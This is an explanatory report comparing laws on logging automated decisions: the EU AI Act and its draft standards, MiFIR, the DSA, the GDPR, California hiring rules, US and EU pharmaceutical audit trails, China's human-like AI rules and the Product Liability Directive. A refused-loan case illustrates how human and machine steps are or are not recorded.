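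To save time, the European bodies may publish a standard without a formal vote if the first round of comments ends positively. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then deal with the comments in the next version. A criticism of the linking rule could therefore be accepted but still come too late for December 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard has legal force only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Companies may also comply in other ways, but then they have to show it themselves.

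### The loan file under the Act

The table applies if the loan is made after 2 December 2027, the scoring program is too new for the exemption, and the classifier is the only high-risk system.

| Record | Holder | Legal basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip and extracted income of 1,300 | Bank | None for the extraction; the classifier's log may include the income |
| Version of the language model | Language-model provider | None for a single answer |
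| Score of 0.31 and version of the classifier | Scoring supplier or bank, whoever controls the log | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), if the score is relevant to their purposes |
| Thresholds, and who chose them | Bank | None; Article 27 requires only a general description of the process |
| Note "recommend decline" | Bank | None |
| Handlers' training and authority | Bank and contractor | Articles 4 and 26(2), without a set form of record |
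| Ticket, 19-hour wait and 40-second review | Contractor | None |
| What the handler saw, did and gave as a reason | Contractor | None |
| Explanation to the applicant | Bank | Article 86 |

If the bank is the provider of one combined system, the first five rows improve, because the extracted income, the model version and the referral all become events inside a high-risk system. The last steps hardly change, because the contractor's ticketing software is not an AI system. Its entries are therefore not logs that an AI system generated, and Article 26(6) does not apply to them.

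The Act does not require the companies to use a shared case number, record which documents passed from one to the other, or confirm that anybody accepted the case. It also does not require a record that nobody opened the payslip. It does not use the concept of a handoff or the definitions of control transfer that the 24970 draft repeats. A bank could comply with every logging duty in the Act and still be unable to show what happened between "send to review queue" and the refusal letter.

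### The case for light wording, and the case against

The strongest reason for leaving Article 12 so open is that it covers such varied systems. A lift controller makes thousands of small adjustments a day and no decisions about people, while an exam-marking program makes a few thousand decisions a year, each of which a student may contest. A list of fields to record that suited one would not suit the other.

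CEN adds that developers often cannot know which events matter until a system is in use, and that an event's importance can change later. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down. OpenTelemetry's field names changed within a couple of years, so a regulation that had copied them would already be out of date.

Privacy is another reason to limit what the law requires. If banks had to store every payslip and a record of every second of a handler's work, they would hold a large collection of sensitive data, much of which nobody would ever need. Leaving the choice to the company lets it weigh the risk of a missing record against the risk of a leak.

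These arguments support a general rule, but they don't rule out adding specific lists for particular uses. The legislators wrote a short list for remote biometric identification, and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping names the exact events at which a driver and a car exchange control. Annex III is already divided by use. A minimum list for credit scoring could contain the case number, the inputs to the score, the threshold, the reviewer's number, the documents the reviewer opened and the action taken. For one loan, this is less text than the refusal letter. Most of it is already in some company's database, so the main extra work would be keeping it together. The law could require the bank to delete it after a fixed period.

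The open wording also lets the provider choose which events to log, even though the log may later expose its own conduct. A provider that considers misread incomes a low risk will log little about them, and will then have little evidence that its judgement was wrong. The provider must justify its choice in writing, but this helps only if an inspector reads the justification before the harm occurs.

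Finally, standards bodies set the detail, and the public can hardly follow their work. The draft on human oversight costs at least 105.20 euros to read, which is a small sum for a bank but may deter an applicant. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request concerns AI standards in general, but it matters particularly for logging because the condition on linking events is in the draft standard and not in the Act. That condition will probably determine how much of a decision chain anybody can reconstruct.

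## Record-keeping duties under other laws

Several laws outside the AI Act require records of automated decisions, and a few require companies to state whether a person or a machine took a particular step. None of these laws would produce a full record of the refusal in the loan case. But some have applied for years, so there is evidence of what companies enter when they have to choose between "person" and "machine".

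### Financial trades: one name per field

MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies the MiFID II directive, requires investment firms in the European Union to report most of their trades in financial instruments to a supervisor by the end of the next working day. The reports help supervisors find insider trading and market manipulation. In the 65-field report, field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell, if the firm traded for itself or managed the client's money at its own discretion. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, for example on which exchange.

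Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and lets an algorithm split the order and choose the exchanges. In its report of the trade, the firm enters the manager in field 57 and the algorithm's code in field 59. Each algorithm must have its own code, which the firm must use consistently and may not reassign to another algorithm. A supervisor who suspects one algorithm can therefore find every trade reported under its code.

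Each field holds only one name, although several people and programs often take part. If several people made the investment decision, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility. If a person and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible. The guidelines of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, treat these two outcomes separately. If the client gave specific instructions for the trade, the firm enters "NORE" in field 59, according to an example reproduced by Better Regulation.

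The firm must set its criteria for primary responsibility in advance, which makes it harder to blame whoever is convenient after a bad trade. But the firm writes those criteria itself. If banks had to report loan refusals this way, one bank could name Handler 17, the last person who acted, and another could name the program that produced the score, for the same chain of events. Neither report would mention the other participant. A field that accepted several names, each with its role, would avoid this.

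The fields also lose information when a trade involves two firms. In a September answer, ESMA (2020) considered a firm that trades through another firm's algorithm. The first firm reports which of its own people or algorithms was primarily responsible for using the other firm's algorithm, and it must leave out the other firm's code. A supervisor can see the whole chain only by combining both firms' reports, which works only if both have to report. Investment firms must keep the data on their orders and trades for five years.

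### Online platforms: billions of statements

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a company that hosts users' content in the EU to give the user a *statement of reasons* when it removes a post, makes one less visible or suspends an account. The statement must disclose any use of automation in detecting the content and, separately, in deciding what to do about it. Online platforms, except small ones, must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission has run since 25 September 2023.

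The database form has a yes-or-no field for automated detection and a field for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

| What happened | Automated detection | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds a post and removes it | Yes | Fully |
| Software finds a post and recommends removal; a moderator agrees | Yes | Partially |
| A user reports a post; software removes it | No | Fully |
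| A user reports a post; a moderator removes it | No | Not automated |

Under these definitions, the refused loan would be a partially automated decision. A refusal after a handler had spent half an hour on the payslip would be classed the same way, because the form has no field for what the handler saw or how long they took.

The size of the database makes it difficult to include more detail. In September 2026 the European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 per second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That figure is a poor guide to how social networks treat posts, because a few marketplaces supply most of the statements. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that regroups the data by month, Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

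Platforms fill in the fields themselves, and early research found problems with the results. *Automated Transparency* (2024) concluded that the structure of the database left platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed. A separate analysis compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies.

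The Commission has since introduced a common template for the transparency reports. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the template's categories match those of the database so that officials can check the two against each other. Officials should be able to catch a platform that reports 10% automation in one place and 60% in the other, but they will not catch one whose internal system labels every quick click by a moderator as "not automated", because the same label will appear in both. Finding that error would require inspecting the platform's own logs, and the DSA does not specify how long platforms must keep them.

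### Data protection: explaining what was actually done

The GDPR requires companies to keep a register of their processing activities, but the register describes types of processing, not individual decisions. The bank could enter "credit assessment of loan applicants" once and never mention case LN-48213. The pressure to keep a record of each case comes mainly from the applicant's right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court clarified in February 2025.

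In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It did so even though the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles but does not have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, since few customers could use it.

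The judges also suggested explaining a decision by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan, the bank could write: "We used an income of 1,300 euros and calculated a risk of 0.31. With an income of 3,100 euros, the risk would have been 0.08." The bank can write this only if it can still rerun the case. Under the judgment, it must explain the procedure and principles *actually* applied, so a general leaflet on credit scoring is not enough.

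If the scoring supplier objects that the details are a trade secret, the company must now show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025).

This right to an explanation depends on whether the decision was solely automated, so the SCHUFA judgment and the tests of human involvement are relevant here too. The GDPR does not list what a company must record about the human step, so a company that has to prove human involvement, as Uber did in Amsterdam, chooses its own evidence.

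The applicant may be able to obtain some of that evidence. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to learn from the bank's logs when and why people had looked at it, but to get the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. By the same reasoning, the loan applicant could ask when anybody opened the payslip, though the request would produce nothing if nobody logged openings. If the log covers every opening and contains none before the refusal, the applicant would know the review was superficial.

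The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping these records. It allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires, so a bank could reasonably keep the file until the applicant can no longer sue, but not forever.

The United Kingdom changed its version of the rules in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Companies may make such decisions more freely than before unless they use sensitive data, but they must inform the person and offer a way to comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The act does not define a record of meaningful involvement either. In the EU, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to let companies use a contract as the legal basis for an automated decision even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal also contained no duty to log the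 human review.

### Hiring in California: four years for everything

Under California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, employers must keep employment records, including data from automated-decision systems, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The four years run from the date the record was created or the date of the personnel action, such as a rejection, whichever is later. The earlier period was two years.

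The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires employers to keep any data that went into the system or came out of it, data on the resulting decisions, and data used to adapt the system to a particular employer. Employers must also keep their selection criteria. Applied to the loan case, this would cover the income of 1,300, the score of 0.31, the threshold of 0.25 and the refusal.

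The California rules do not require employers to distinguish machine steps from human ones in their records. Suppose software scores 800 job applicants, rejects the 500 who score below 60 and passes the others to a recruiter, who rejects 290 of them. The employer must keep all the scores and outcomes but need not record which 500 rejections came from the software. An investigator could probably work that out from the cut-off and the timestamps, but it would be much harder if the recruiter had received all 800 applications, each with a recommendation attached.

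This gap has a good reason, which is that the rules cover software that merely "facilitates" a human decision as well as software that decides alone, so an employer cannot escape them by adding a recruiter who approves everything. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) contrasts this with privacy laws in other states, such as Texas, that restrict only solely automated profiling. California avoids the argument about whether 40 seconds was a real review, but an applicant still needs to separate the software's role from the recruiter's to find out which one discriminated.

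Suppliers are the other weak point. A draft would also have required anyone who sells or provides such a system to keep records, but the council removed this requirement, according to Littler's *California approves landmark AI employment regulations*. The duty applies to records that the employer or another covered body "created or received". If a supplier sends only a shortlist and keeps everyone else's scores, the employer may never receive the data that a rejected applicant needs. A supplier that screens applicants on the employer's behalf can count as its agent. The rules treat agents as employers, so that supplier may have to keep the records itself, though one that only sells the software probably does not. Data Protection Report suggests that employers use their contracts to require that data be retained or returned.

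### Medicines: audit trails that name the operator

The duty to document who did what is much older for drug makers. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11, a regulation from 1997, sets conditions for keeping required records electronically. The software must generate an audit trail with the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not hide the earlier value. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as "review" or "approval".

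Suppose a camera system with an AI model inspects vials for particles and marks one as "reject". A technician looks at the vial and changes the entry to "accept". The audit trail would show both values, the technician and the time, so an inspector could see that a person overrode the model. Here, too, agreement leaves less evidence than a correction, because if the technician accepts the model's result, the file may contain only a signature with the meaning "review".

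Part 11 is somewhat weaker in practice than its text suggests, because the US Food and Drug Administration announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. Companies must still comply with the other rules on their records. They must also keep an audit trail for as long as the record it belongs to, which for a batch of medicine usually means at least a year after the expiry date.

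The EU's equivalent of Part 11 is Annex 11 (2011) of its guide to good manufacturing practice. It leaves more to the manufacturer, who should consider an audit trail based on a risk assessment. But it is stricter than Part 11 in two respects. Anyone who changes or deletes important data should document the reason, and systems should record who confirms data as well as who enters or changes it. A technician who accepted the model's result would therefore be named in the record. Manufacturers keep batch records for a year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer.

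A new Annex 22 would add rules for AI. The draft from July 2025 covers models that do not change while in use and always give the same output for the same input. It would keep generative AI out of the most critical tasks. The most relevant provision would require manufacturers to keep records of human review if they test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Depending on the risk, the reviewer might have to check every output. Requiring records is sensible, because a company that relies on human review to justify less testing should be able to show that the review takes place.

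Annex 22 is still not in force. European inspectors have finished reviewing the comments on it, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*. The software company Scilife says the target for sending a final text to the Commission is the last quarter of 2026. In mid-November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described it as a draft. The 2011 text of Annex 11 applies until a revised version replaces it.

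These rules would be hard to apply to a platform that issues thousands of statements a minute. Medicine factories make fewer decisions of this kind, and a mistake can injure many patients, so a signed reason is worth the time. A bank's referred loans are more like a factory's batches than a platform's product listings. If the contractor handles 60 cases an hour, requiring each handler to confirm the income by name would add a few seconds to each case.

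### China: the human takeover that disappeared

The laws described so far require records of human steps that companies choose to include, but China considered making a human step compulsory. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. The company also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and its safety assessment had to cover how such takeovers worked.

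The final version no longer requires the takeover (Geopolitechs, *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*). Regulators issued it in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). In such an emergency, Article 13 now requires "necessary intervention measures", such as offering help, and prompt contact with the guardian or emergency contact. The article also covers users who face or have suffered a major financial loss. The safety assessment must cover "intervention management" instead of takeovers.

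Software could apparently do all of this without any employee reading the conversation. A chatbot could display a crisis line's number and automatically text the user's mother. The draft would have transferred control of the conversation to a person, whereas the final text requires the company to pass information to somebody outside the company, who may be asleep and cannot control what the chatbot writes next.

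Geopolitechs considers the change pragmatic, and there are arguments for that view. A service with millions of users would need trained staff around the clock, and an untrained employee suddenly joining a conversation about suicide could make matters worse. Some users might also stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew a stranger could join. But a takeover would have been easy to record and check because it has a start, an end and a named person. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder to store similar exchanges between driver and car. "Necessary intervention" is vague, so an inspector will find it harder to establish whether the company did enough.

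The final rules require companies to keep network logs "in accordance with law". China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months. The logs concern the operation and security of the network, and neither text requires them to separate human from automated interventions. Companies must also preserve records when they restrict or stop a service because of a major safety risk. Users may copy or delete their chat history, so a family could have its own copy of a conversation, or an investigator could find a record of the message to the mother but not of the conversation that prompted it.

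If no other law sets a penalty, companies that refuse to correct a violation of the rules, or commit a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about 25,000 euros. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which is a more serious threat to a large provider than the fines.

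### When the record is missing

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that cannot or will not produce evidence may lose in court, although the directive does not require anyone to keep a log. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

Normally, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is difficult if the manufacturer has all the evidence. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can require the manufacturer to compile documents from the data it has, rather than deliver unsorted log entries.

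Consider an insulin pump whose software calculates the doses. It delivers too much insulin and injures a patient. The outcome of a claim could depend on what happened to the pump's log:

- If the manufacturer has the log and refuses to disclose it after a court order, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
- If a safety law required the pump to be able to log its operation and it could not, the court can presume a defect for that reason. The directive's preamble gives this example, which will become important once the AI Act's logging rules apply to medical devices in August 2028.
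- If no law required a log and the manufacturer never made one, it has nothing to disclose. The patient can still benefit from a presumption if the pump obviously malfunctioned, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log may be its best evidence. An honest manufacturer therefore has a reason to record more than the law requires.

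A manufacturer that expects its log to be damaging has less incentive to keep it. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at its disposal", which probably does not include a log that the company lawfully deleted before anyone complained. Claims can arise up to ten years after a product comes onto the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, while the AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months. A manufacturer could delete its logs after seven months and truthfully tell the court that they no longer exist. National courts may draw their own conclusions from a suspicious deletion, but requiring manufacturers to keep logs for as long as claims can arise would have been more dependable.

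The directive also makes it less important to separate the machine's contribution from a person's. If a pump is defective, the manufacturer is liable to the patient in full, even if a nurse confirmed the wrong dose without checking it. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, and a record of what the nurse saw would matter in that dispute.

The directive does not help the loan applicant because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore creates no presumption against a bank that has no record of why it refused the loan.

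### The regimes compared

| Regime | What companies record | Who keeps it | For how long | Are machine and human steps told apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFIR trade reports | The person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for its execution | Investment firm; the supervisor receives the report | Five years at the firm | Yes, but only one name per field |
| Digital Services Act | Reasons for each restriction; automated detection; degree of automation in the decision | Platform; public database | No period in the act for platforms; the database's public overview covers 180 days | Yes, but "partially automated" covers any kind of review |
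| GDPR | A general register; in practice, whatever the company needs to explain and defend a decision | The company responsible for the data | No longer than the purpose requires | Not as a required field, though the company must prove human involvement if it relies on it |
| California employment rules | Applications, selection criteria, system inputs and outputs, outcomes | Employer, and agents that act for it | Four years | No |
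| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines) | Operator actions that create, change or delete records; signatures with their meaning | Manufacturer | As long as the underlying record | Largely, because each human action carries a name |
| Annex 11 (EU medicines) | Changes, deletions and reasons; who entered, changed or confirmed data | Manufacturer | For batch records, one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer | Largely, for the same reason |
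| Draft Annex 22 (EU medicines) | Tests of the model; records of human review where it replaces some testing | Manufacturer | Not in force | Yes, for those reviews |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Network logs; records of measures against major safety risks | Service provider | At least six months for network logs | No; the draft's human takeover is gone |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing by itself; courts can order disclosure of existing evidence | Manufacturer, if it chooses to | No storage duty; claims possible for ten years, or 25 for late injuries | No |
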